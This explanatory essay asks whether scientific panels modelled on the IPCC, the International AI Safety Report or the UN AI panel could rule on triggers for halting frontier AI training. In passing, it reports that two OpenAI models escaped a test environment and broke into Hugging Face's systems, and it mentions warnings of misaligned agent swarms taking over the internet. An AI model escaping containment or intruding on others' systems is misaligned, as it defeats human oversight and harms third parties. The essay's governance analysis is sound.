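# Scientific expert panels as the body that rules on AI halt triggers

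## What would an expert panel have to decide before AI training is halted?

A conditional halt is an agreement to stop some AI training if a stated condition is met. Until then, developers carry on as usual, unlike under an immediate pause such as the six-month one that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute requested in a 2023 open letter. Training is the stage at which a model acquires its abilities by processing huge amounts of data on specialised chips. The proposals concern frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

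A halt trigger is the condition under which AI training must stop. Most proposed triggers describe a capability, which is hard to measure. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but a model's performance changes with the tools and instructions it receives, and two competent testers can draw different conclusions from the same results. Someone therefore has to examine the evidence and rule on whether the condition has been met. One candidate is a panel of scientists. Governments have long relied on such panels to survey the evidence on climate change, and the United Nations now has one for AI, though its mandate is to assess evidence, not to make rulings.

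OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models escaped a closed test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. OpenAI's safety policy pledges to pause development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts believed the episode might have crossed that line, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did.

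### The calls of 2026 to pace the frontier

During 2026 developers began asking for a way to slow down together. On 4 June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*. In it, co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro wrote that the world should have "the option to slow" or temporarily pause frontier development, as Quartz (2026) reported. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Anthropic said that labs would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who oversees it. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that no existing body had the standing to call one.

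Four days later, OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) argued in *Built for broad benefit* for an international organisation that would let the world take coordinated action, including slowing frontier development "when needed". They did not say who would decide when a slowdown was needed.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other labs published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for doing so. Few of them seem to have wanted an immediate halt. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support.

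In September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the labs to immediately negotiate a common pacing framework. They wanted third parties to be able to verify the framework independently, but named none (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with access close to an employee's, and gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example (Amodei, 2026). These evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, but would have no role in ordering a stop. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting" training.

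On 30 November, Amodei (2026) again called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but also proposed that government should be able to block a training run that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter commentary published the same day, described the result as close to a licence to train, with a qualified agency applying capability thresholds. Of all the 2026 texts, this commentary comes closest to naming a body that would decide on a halt, and that body is a regulator. Scientists could still supply the finding on which the regulator acts.

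In the other text, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on the capability of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quoted their two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes thought this was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

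That complaint has some force because Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach, as Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They did suggest perplexity as a measure, which scores how well a model predicts text. A limit based on that score alone might not need a referee, but they also wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity does not measure.

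Under some published schemes for halting AI training, the ruling on whether a trigger has been met falls either to specialist evaluators of AI models or to a network of safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI. A scientific panel would be a third option.

### An invented trigger

An expert panel might have to decide whether a trigger such as *AI systems have at least doubled the pace of AI research at any developer* has been met. This trigger is invented for illustration and does not come from any law, treaty or company policy.

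Before looking at any evidence, the panel's members would have to agree on what the trigger's terms mean. The pace of research has no standard unit, so they might count experiments or measure how fast new models improve on a set of tests. They would also need a baseline for "doubled". They could compare a developer's pace with its pace a year earlier, which is easy to observe but mixes the effect of AI with that of new staff and new chips. Or they could compare it with the pace the same developer would reach today without its AI tools. This would isolate the effect of AI, but the members would have to estimate that pace because nobody can observe it directly.

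In November 2026 an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). That doubling would not by itself meet the hypothetical trigger, which requires AI systems to have caused the speedup.

Nor would a striking statistic about automation be enough. Anthropic said that as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, a figure that The Next Web repeated. To get from there to the pace of research, the panel would need two other numbers: the share of research time that coding used to take, *f*, and the factor by which AI speeds coding up, *s*. If the steps of a project follow one another and everything else stays the same, the overall speed-up is

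1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*),

a formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose coding took 60% of the time and AI makes it six times faster. The pace then exactly doubles, and the answer is yes. If coding took 55% of the time, the speed-up is about 1.85 and the answer is no. Below 50%, even instantaneous coding could not double the pace. A disagreement of five percentage points over how researchers once spent their days, which few companies will have recorded with any care, could therefore decide whether training stops.

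### Assessment and determination

Given numbers like these, scientists can write an assessment or make a determination. An assessment describes what the evidence shows and how sure they are of it. For the invented trigger, they might report with moderate confidence that AI has probably raised the pace of research at the leading developer by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.4. A determination is a yes-or-no ruling on whether the trigger has come true. The panel members could all sign that assessment and still split over the determination, because the range extends below and above the threshold of two.

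The panel may also conclude that it cannot tell whether the trigger has been met. An assessment can report that uncertainty, but a determination has to be yes or no, so the rules must specify in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under a simple halt trigger, training continues unless the panel says yes, so the developer gets the benefit of the doubt. Altman and Brockman's second principle reverses this once a model reaches a threshold, because the developer must then demonstrate its safeguards before going further, though someone still has to rule that the model has reached the threshold.

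A panel can make two errors: a false alarm, where it rules that the trigger has been met when it has not, and a missed crossing, where it fails to rule that the trigger has been met when it has. A missed crossing can result from delay as well as from a mistaken "no". If AI meets the trigger by doubling the pace of research in March and the panel is still deliberating in September, developers will have trained for six months past the point at which they had agreed to stop.

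A false alarm hurts the developers who stop and those who would have gained from their work, while a missed threshold crossing puts everybody at risk. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. With the same evidence, a panel can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. More evidence would reduce both, but gathering it takes time.

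### What the panel would need

A panel would have little time to rule. In the fifteen weeks from 7 April to 21 July 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades, then called for a pause mechanism, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In November, Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a markedly stronger model to improve future ones, which suggests a rough deadline. A panel that took longer would rule after the developer had started using the model to build its successors. Under the invented trigger, the panel would need to rule even faster, within weeks and preferably days, because at double the pace every month of deliberation allows two months of progress at the old rate.

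The members would also need evidence that developers do not publish. Records of how researchers spend their time, and of what happens when they work without AI help, exist only inside the companies, if they exist at all. Some of the most important models are also kept internal. One of the two in the Hugging Face incident was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. And because the hypothetical trigger covers "any developer", the panel could rule that it had been met after examining one company, but could not safely rule that it hadn't until it had examined them all, including any that refused access.

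The members would have to use that evidence to give a clear answer on facts that informed people dispute. Amodei asked for a well-defined administrative process, so that blocking a training run would not rest on "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supported giving government the power to block runs but thought contested judgement calls were practically unavoidable in the present state of risk assessment. The invented trigger supports Lifland's view, because a good procedure can fix who decides, by when and on what evidence, but the members would still have to decide whether the speed-up was 1.85 or 2.

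The panel must be independent, because people may suspect that money or politics decided a close call. Developers have a stake in the ruling, and so do many investors. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI by the summer of 2026. Governments also have a stake. Some fear losing ground to a rival country, and Nolan described the Trump administration as restricting and releasing frontier models that summer with few rules and little transparency.

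Independence also helps persuade the developers who have to stop to accept the ruling. The signatories of the July letter acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any lab from slowing down alone. A developer is therefore likely to accept a halt only if its rivals stop too. This is a problem for the invented trigger, because the evidence might come from a single company. If only that company had to stop, it would have a strong reason to hide its records. If all had to stop, most of them would be obeying a finding about a competitor whose records they had never seen.

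Finally, there has to be an agreed consequence if the panel rules that a trigger has been met. Otherwise the ruling would have no more effect than an assessment. The effect also depends heavily on which activity stops. Anthropic, for instance, delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland estimates that this postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. If a trigger concerns the pace of research, a halt that stops large training runs but not the research itself could achieve very little, even if it comes on time.

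## How does the IPCC reach agreed findings, and how long does it take?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its members are 195 governments, which commission the reports, comment on drafts and approve the summaries. Volunteer scientists write the reports. The IPCC does no research of its own, so these scientists summarize published research, using set terms such as "likely" to show how sure they are.

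In each assessment cycle, one working group writes a report on the physical science of climate change, a second on its impacts and a third on ways of limiting it. A synthesis report then combines the three. All four reports are assessments, not determinations, and must stay neutral on policy.

### From outline to final draft

A report begins with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (the experts whom governments elect to lead the IPCC's work) nominate people to attend, and those chosen draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. De Pryck, who observed IPCC plenary sessions for years, found in *Governmental Approval* that delegates fight over single words even at this stage. Some have opposed the term "fossil fuel", for instance, because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention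 away from the main causes of warming.

Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors. Under the IPCC (2013) rulebook, the Bureau of each working group makes the selection and may also choose experts whom nobody nominated. The authors should represent the range of scientific views, and a team should normally include at least two people from developing countries. According to Hicks and Ward, the physical science report of 2013 had 209 lead authors and 50 review editors from 39 countries, as well as more than 600 contributing authors.

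These authors work mainly from peer-reviewed research. They may also use industry reports, and even unpublished material if they can justify it, but they have to provide a copy that reviewers can ask to see. They may not rely on results they have only been told about.

Drafts then go through three rounds of review. Experts comment on the first draft for at least six weeks and normally eight. Governments and experts then both comment on the second draft for at least eight weeks. Finally, governments send written comments on the summary for policymakers, the short document that most officials will read, again over at least eight weeks. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have properly considered every substantial comment, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Under the IPCC's rules, the three rounds take at least 22 weeks in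 total, not counting writing or revision, although governments can agree to shorten them.

### What governments can change and what authors can refuse

Governments "accept" the chapters of an IPCC report, meaning that they judge them comprehensive and balanced as a whole without going through the wording. The authors remain responsible for the content. Governments "approve" the summary, which requires delegates and authors to agree on the text line by line. If the approved summary differs from a chapter, the authors adjust the chapter to make it consistent.

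At an approval session, the authors sit on a podium while government delegates go through the summary one sentence at a time. When a delegate objects, the authors may defend the sentence or suggest another wording. If a few countries remain unhappy, their delegates withdraw with the authors to a "huddle" at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many countries are unhappy, the chair sets up a contact group led by two government delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and its discussions can go on for days. The delegates eventually agree on the sentence, delete it or record a disagreement. Under the IPCC's principles, they should use "all best endeavours to reach consensus", and if that fails, a government can have its differing view recorded. Few governments do this in the summary itself because, as De Pryck notes, delegates dislike seeing their country named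 there.

The authors have little formal power at this stage. The rules provide only that the leading authors "should be consulted" to keep the summary consistent with the report. In practice, governments can hardly force through a change the authors reject, because the IPCC would face severe criticism. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the fifth assessment, recalled that in 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. After the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides agreed the next day.

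However, the authors have the least power over deletions. They can usually keep false statements out of the summary, but they have no sure way to stop a true one from being cut. This is tolerable in a survey of climate science because the deleted material remains in the chapters, but it would matter far more for a panel whose entire output was one sentence.

### Time from request to approval

A cycle lasts six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The current cycle, the seventh, began in July 2023 and should end with a synthesis report in 2029, according to Keating's *Q&A* (2026). The approval session takes up little of that time. In 2013 governments dealt with the physical science summary in four days, from 23 to 26 September. According to De Pryck, a session usually lasts one week, or two when delegates meet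 online, as they did for the three working group reports of 2021 and 2022.

The IPCC can move faster when it has a narrow question and a deadline. At the Paris climate summit in December 2015, governments asked it to deliver a special report in 2018 on global warming of 1.5°C. The IPCC's 2016 timetable set aside weeks in 2018 for the final government review and the approval. Governments approved the summary in October 2018, 34 months after the request. That was quick for the IPCC, but more than eleven times as long as the 90 days at the upper end of Amodei's proposed wait.

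The IPCC can also use a shorter process to produce a technical paper. Its authors send a draft to experts and governments at the same time for at least four weeks of review, revise it, and send it to governments for at least four more weeks. They then finish it in consultation with the Bureau. Governments do not vote on the paper or go through it line by line. However, it may use only material that earlier IPCC reports relied on, and it must carry a notice that the panel has not formally accepted or approved it.

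### What consensus does to the findings

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed studies that had compared IPCC projections with what later happened, and concluded that the scientists had underestimated changes more often than they had exaggerated them. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Brysse and her colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They think that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

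Their most detailed case is the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose breakup could raise the sea by three to six metres over centuries or millennia. Before the IPCC's fourth assessment in 2007, new observations showed that parts of the ice were changing much faster than the models had simulated. The IPCC authors considered several responses, such as presenting rough estimates from simpler methods or labelling their figures a probable lower bound. They left any future acceleration of the ice flow out of their numbers and projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several of the IPCC authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgement the evidence allowed, and Brysse and colleagues accept that this may be so.

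An episode from 1992 helps to explain this caution. NASA scientists warned that February that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic in spring. The chemistry behind the warning was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for some climate scenarios had been worse than what the IPCC published.

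The studies of this bias are few, partly use the same data, and include cases that do not fit. The IPCC's first report projected more warming than followed, and its statements on hurricanes were slightly stronger than those of another expert group. Alexis Berg, a Harvard climate researcher quoted in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, rejected the idea that the field had completely misjudged the pace of change, and said that its projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. Brysse and colleagues only suggest that the bias is stronger in groups than in individuals, and say this needs more research. The West Antarctic case is still useful because the authors left the numbers out themselves, so removing governments from the process would not have restored them. A panel with the same habit that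 ruled on halt triggers would miss cases where a trigger had been crossed.

Governments also filter the findings when they approve a report's summary. In 2014, while approving the summary of the fifth assessment's report on limiting climate change, they fought over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Both mattered to the Paris Agreement negotiations then under way. The approved summary left out the graph, and authors complained that they had produced a summary by policymakers instead of one for them. This makes it hard to believe Sir John Houghton, who had helped to lead the IPCC and wrote in 2007 that no change to a summary had ever been made for political reasons. But De Pryck found that most government comments make the text clearer, and that some usefully check abstract statements against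 reality.

### What approval buys

The IPCC's defenders think its influence comes from line-by-line approval, because a government that has agreed to every sentence cannot easily dispute the science when it negotiates a treaty. Chris Field and Vicente Barros, two former leaders of the IPCC, called the result "broadly shared ownership of scientific knowledge". Many people credit the fifth assessment with informing the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, and campaigners have since used approved summaries as evidence in court.

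Approval binds governments less than this suggests. After governments approved the 1.5°C report, the United States added a statement to the meeting's record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. Two months later, at a UN climate summit, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report. Approval made it awkward for these governments to call the findings wrong, but it did not oblige them to act on the findings.

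### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The slow procedure does not catch every mistake. The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. That date had no sound scientific basis, yet it remained in the report through every round of review. After the error became a scandal, the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body formed by the world's leading science academies, to examine its procedures. The council published its review on 31 August 2010.

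Governments took up the recommendations over several sessions. In May 2011 they adopted a formal procedure for correcting errors, and that November they made further decisions, including on expert review and approval sessions (IPCC 2011). They last amended the rules in October 2013, and those rules still applied in 2026. When governments discussed the IPCC's principles and procedures in March 2026, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from inside the meetings, described friction there too.

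The IPCC's correction procedure would suit a halt ruling badly. If the authors deny an error, a first group of reviewers and then an independent committee may have to examine the claim. The IPCC allows two months to appoint each group and two more for each to respond, or eight months in all. The procedure also excludes evidence that appeared after the report's cut-off date. A developer that had stopped training because of a false alarm would probably have that kind of evidence.

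### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments have been unable to agree since January 2024 on when the three main reports of the current cycle should appear. The second "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's periodic review of the world's progress on climate change, ends in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three reports finished in time for it. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour and allow wider participation (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). The argument has some substance, since a small ministry cannot review thousands of pages as fast as a large one, but a later date would also keep the findings out of the stocktake.

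The dispute over the timetable for the seventh assessment report (AR7) has strained the IPCC. The session in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025 closed more than 30 hours late without a timetable, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). By the fourth failure, in Lima that October, observers spoke of "deepening mistrust", as Carbon Brief reported in *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. At the sixth, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed the choice to four schedules, which *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists. All four would deliver the physical science report in April or May 2028, but the date for the last of the three reports ranges from September 2028 to July 2029. The IPCC selected the authors in August 2025, so even the fastest schedule allows 32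 months for the first report.

Governments also failed to agree on a budget in Addis Ababa, which left the IPCC with what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) called a "serious funding crisis". Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that governments resumed online in December and early on the 4th agreed on a budget for 2027, but put off the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he is right, the countries that wanted a later date have largely got their way without persuading the others, because under consensus they could block a decision by continuing to disagree.

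The US government has stopped taking part in the IPCC. It missed the Hangzhou session, its first absence since 1988, and then the Lima session, and it nominated no authors for the seventh assessment. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from the IPCC and 65 other bodies, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The IPCC has no exit procedure, so a member leaves by staying away and withholding money, and could presumably return by sending a delegation. The loss of money is serious, because the country had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal. American scientists are still taking part. Fifty-five of the current reports' authors work at US institutions, and universities and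 philanthropists have been raising money for their travel.

This is a worrying precedent for an AI panel because several of the leading developers are American. A finding that the US government had no part in approving would lack the shared ownership that the IPCC's defenders value, in the country where that ownership would matter most.

### The procedure applied to the invented trigger

If an IPCC-style panel had to rule on the hypothetical trigger, a doubling of the pace of AI research, the 22 weeks of review alone would be too long. In that time, a developer working at twice its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in about ten months. Even the two review rounds for a technical paper would take 56 days of a 60-day limit, and the ban on new evidence would prevent the paper from assessing a model that had just appeared.

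Several steps could take place before anyone suspects that the trigger has been met. The IPCC took two years from the start of its current cycle to select authors, but the panel could choose its members in advance and keep them on call. Governments and scientists could also do the scoping early, by settling what "pace" means, which baseline to use and which records developers must keep.

The panel should keep outside review, but it could be much shorter than the IPCC's. The IPCC needs months partly because a report runs to thousands of pages and anyone with relevant expertise may comment. A ruling on one question would rest on far less material, and a few outside experts could check it in days. They would have to see the developer's records, however, and trade secrets would make it hard to follow the IPCC's practice of showing unpublished sources to any reviewer who asks. With fewer reviewers,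 the ruling would also lose some of the credibility that the IPCC gains from open criticism and published replies.

Government approval is the hardest step to fit into a short timetable. A plenary called at a few days' notice would have to meet online, where approval has taken twice as long. Meeting online would also exclude some countries. Before the December 2026 session, more than 30 African governments warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries had managed to take part (*Q&A*, 2026).

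Line-by-line approval would also work differently on a one-sentence ruling. Delegates who dislike a finding in a climate summary can ask for a caveat or vaguer wording, and usually everyone accepts the result. A yes-or-no ruling can't be softened this way, so a government that wanted its developers to continue training would have to block the sentence or have it deleted. Because training continues unless the panel says yes, a deletion would have the same effect as a "no".

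Governments could instead give their approval at the start. They would approve the definition of the trigger line by line, as they now do with IPCC summaries, and leave scientists to apply it. No government could then object to a definition it had approved, though it could still reject the scientists' measurement. The seventh assessment suggests that agreeing on the text might take years, and advances in AI might make the definition outdated in the meantime. If governments finished in time, this delay would come before AI crossed the threshold rather than after, but no trigger would be in force until they agreed.

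## How do the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel on AI work?

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already survey the science of AI much as the IPCC surveys climate science, but neither requires governments to approve its text. The British government started the report in 2023, and the United Nations set up the panel in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Both produce assessments rather than rulings, but they matter here because a body that ruled on halt triggers would probably draw on the same experts and could copy some of the two bodies' shortcuts.

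### The International AI Safety Report

The report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The British government, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned Bengio to lead a report on what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and the full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published a second edition in February 2026.

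The chair of the International AI Safety Report has more power over its text than any single author has over an IPCC report. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), he appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on the report's scope and wording. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. About 30 countries nominate members, as do the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The advisers meet at least twice while a report is being prepared and comment on the drafts. The chair tries to get them to agree, and if he can't, he decides. Advisers who still disagree can record their view in a footnote or an appendix.

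Ireland's representative dissented from the interim report, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative", according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). The report went ahead with a short note of dissent. At an IPCC session, a delegate with the same complaint could have delayed the summary for days.

Some governments nominate officials, and others nominate academics. In July 2025, the list of nominees on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* pages included Canada's chief science adviser and a computing professor from São Paulo. Australia had not yet nominated anyone.

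It is less clear whether the chair, Bengio, could overrule his writers on a disputed sentence today. The 2024 rules on the chair's powers cover only the first report. The British government meant to revise them before later editions, but by July 2025 it had updated only the list of advisers. According to the second edition, the chair has "ultimate responsibility", but the writing team he leads "jointly had full discretion" over the content. This uncertainty hardly matters in a long survey, where the writers can describe both views, but the rules for a one-sentence ruling would have to say who decides.

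Review of the report is broad but quick. Outside specialists read early drafts of the second edition. The government nominees, a group of senior researchers, civil society organisations and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI then commented on a combined draft, and the writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate. Developers know their own models best, so their comments improve a survey. But they would have a conflict of interest in commenting on a draft ruling on a halt trigger, because the ruling would decide whether they or their competitors had to stop.

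The International AI Safety Report must stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. It discusses "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability, but it does not rule on whether any model has reached one. Bengio and colleagues write that AI development up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance because AI begins to speed up AI research. That last possibility comes close to the invented trigger, but the report can list it as one of three without choosing among them.

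Bengio's team works much faster than the IPCC. The interim report appeared six months after the summit. The team planned the second edition from February to July 2025 and published it seven months later. Since October 2025 it has also published shorter Key Updates between editions, the first on new capabilities and their implications for risk. But even seven months would be far too long for a halt ruling.

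The International AI Safety Report depends heavily on one government and one scientist. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. In early 2025 the UK government (2025) promised to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home, and it was still doing so a year later. The second edition's list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, though American academics helped write that edition and several American companies reviewed it.

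### Who sits on the UN panel and what it may do

The UN panel has a broader base, since all UN member states agreed to create it when they adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus in August 2025. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and produce one summary report a year. They may add thematic briefs when they think it necessary.

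António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, chose the candidates through an open call. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Governments could also nominate people, and Guterres had to give those nominations "due consideration", but he drew up the final list himself. Under the resolution, he had to look for expertise and for a balance of regions and sexes, with no more than two members of the same nationality or from the same employer. He chose 19 women and 21 men, whose fields range from core technical AI to ethics and child safety. At their first meeting they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The members' range of expertise suits a broad report on AI's effects on society, but only some of them would be qualified to judge whether AI had doubled the pace of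 research at a frontier developer.

The General Assembly appointed all 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Guterres said that the panel would let all countries "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the EU and Britain stressed independence, while China wanted the panel to treat helping countries build AI capacity as a "core issue". Ukraine supported the panel but saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert Russia had nominated. Despite the American vote, two of the members are from the United States, the same number as from China.

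Two limits in the panel's mandate would get in the way of a halt ruling. The first is that its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the FAQ adds that the panel will not set rules or enforce standards. If training stopped automatically when the panel found that a model had a certain capability, governments that oppose a halt would surely call the finding prescriptive. They would have a reasonable case, because the members would know what their answer would do, though one could argue that the finding itself prescribes nothing, since the people who wrote the trigger had already chosen the consequence.

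Both bodies write about an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may choose the wrong measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may act too late. These risks correspond roughly to those of a false alarm and a missed crossing. Neither body has to resolve the dilemma, because both leave the choice to governments.

The second limit is that the panel's mandate covers only non-military AI. This would leave a serious gap, because the invented trigger covers "any developer". If AI doubled the pace of research in a defence ministry's laboratory, the panel could not examine the case. A company that trained one model for both civilian and military customers might also argue that part of the evidence lay outside the mandate.

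### How the UN panel settles its text

Resolution 79/325 is four pages long and sets no rule for how the UN panel reaches decisions. According to Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text and left the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to work out the rest. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments makes the rules of procedure. The developing countries had wanted governments to have some say in how the UN panel is run and a larger part in nominating experts, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

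One advantage of the gap is that the panel could presumably adopt a quick procedure for narrow questions without going back to 193 governments. So far it has kept its method loose instead. According to its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the text represents "a broad consensus" and no member "is expected to endorse every single point". This works for a long report, where a member can accept most of the findings and disagree with a few, but a ruling on a halt trigger has only one point, so a member who doesn't endorse it dissents from the whole ruling.

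Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), who study AI policy at Umeå University in Sweden, objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements. The panel's task includes documenting where scientists disagree, and forty experts from so many disciplines must have disagreed about a good deal. Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and explain what happens to minority views. The Safety Report's rules at least let a government's adviser publish an objection.

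The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, nearly four months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The IPCC's three rounds of review alone would have taken five weeks longer than that. The panel saved this time by skipping those rounds. Its findings need no approval from the UN, and its account of the process mentions only the members' own meetings, with wider consultation of outside experts to follow.

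The UN Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due in time for a UN conference on AI governance in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page. The July report cites a study which found that the length of some software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that trend holds, the tasks will become about three to six times as long in the ten months between the two reports. Thematic briefs can cover some developments between annual reports. The panel issued its first, on the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 September 2026, according to its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

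Governments cannot edit the panel's text, but they can influence its future. The co-chairs report to the General Assembly up to twice a year, and a United Nations transcript records one such briefing. More important, the resolution allows the Assembly to decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference during a review of UN digital policy in 2027, well before the members' three-year terms end. If the panel had just halted training at a country's leading developer, at least that country would strongly oppose continuing the panel.

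### The disputes over independence

Governments argued over their own influence on the panel but largely agreed that it should be independent of the big technology companies. Yet four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology firm, according to Oweke, who doubts that the panel can shield its work from the industry. Some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees.

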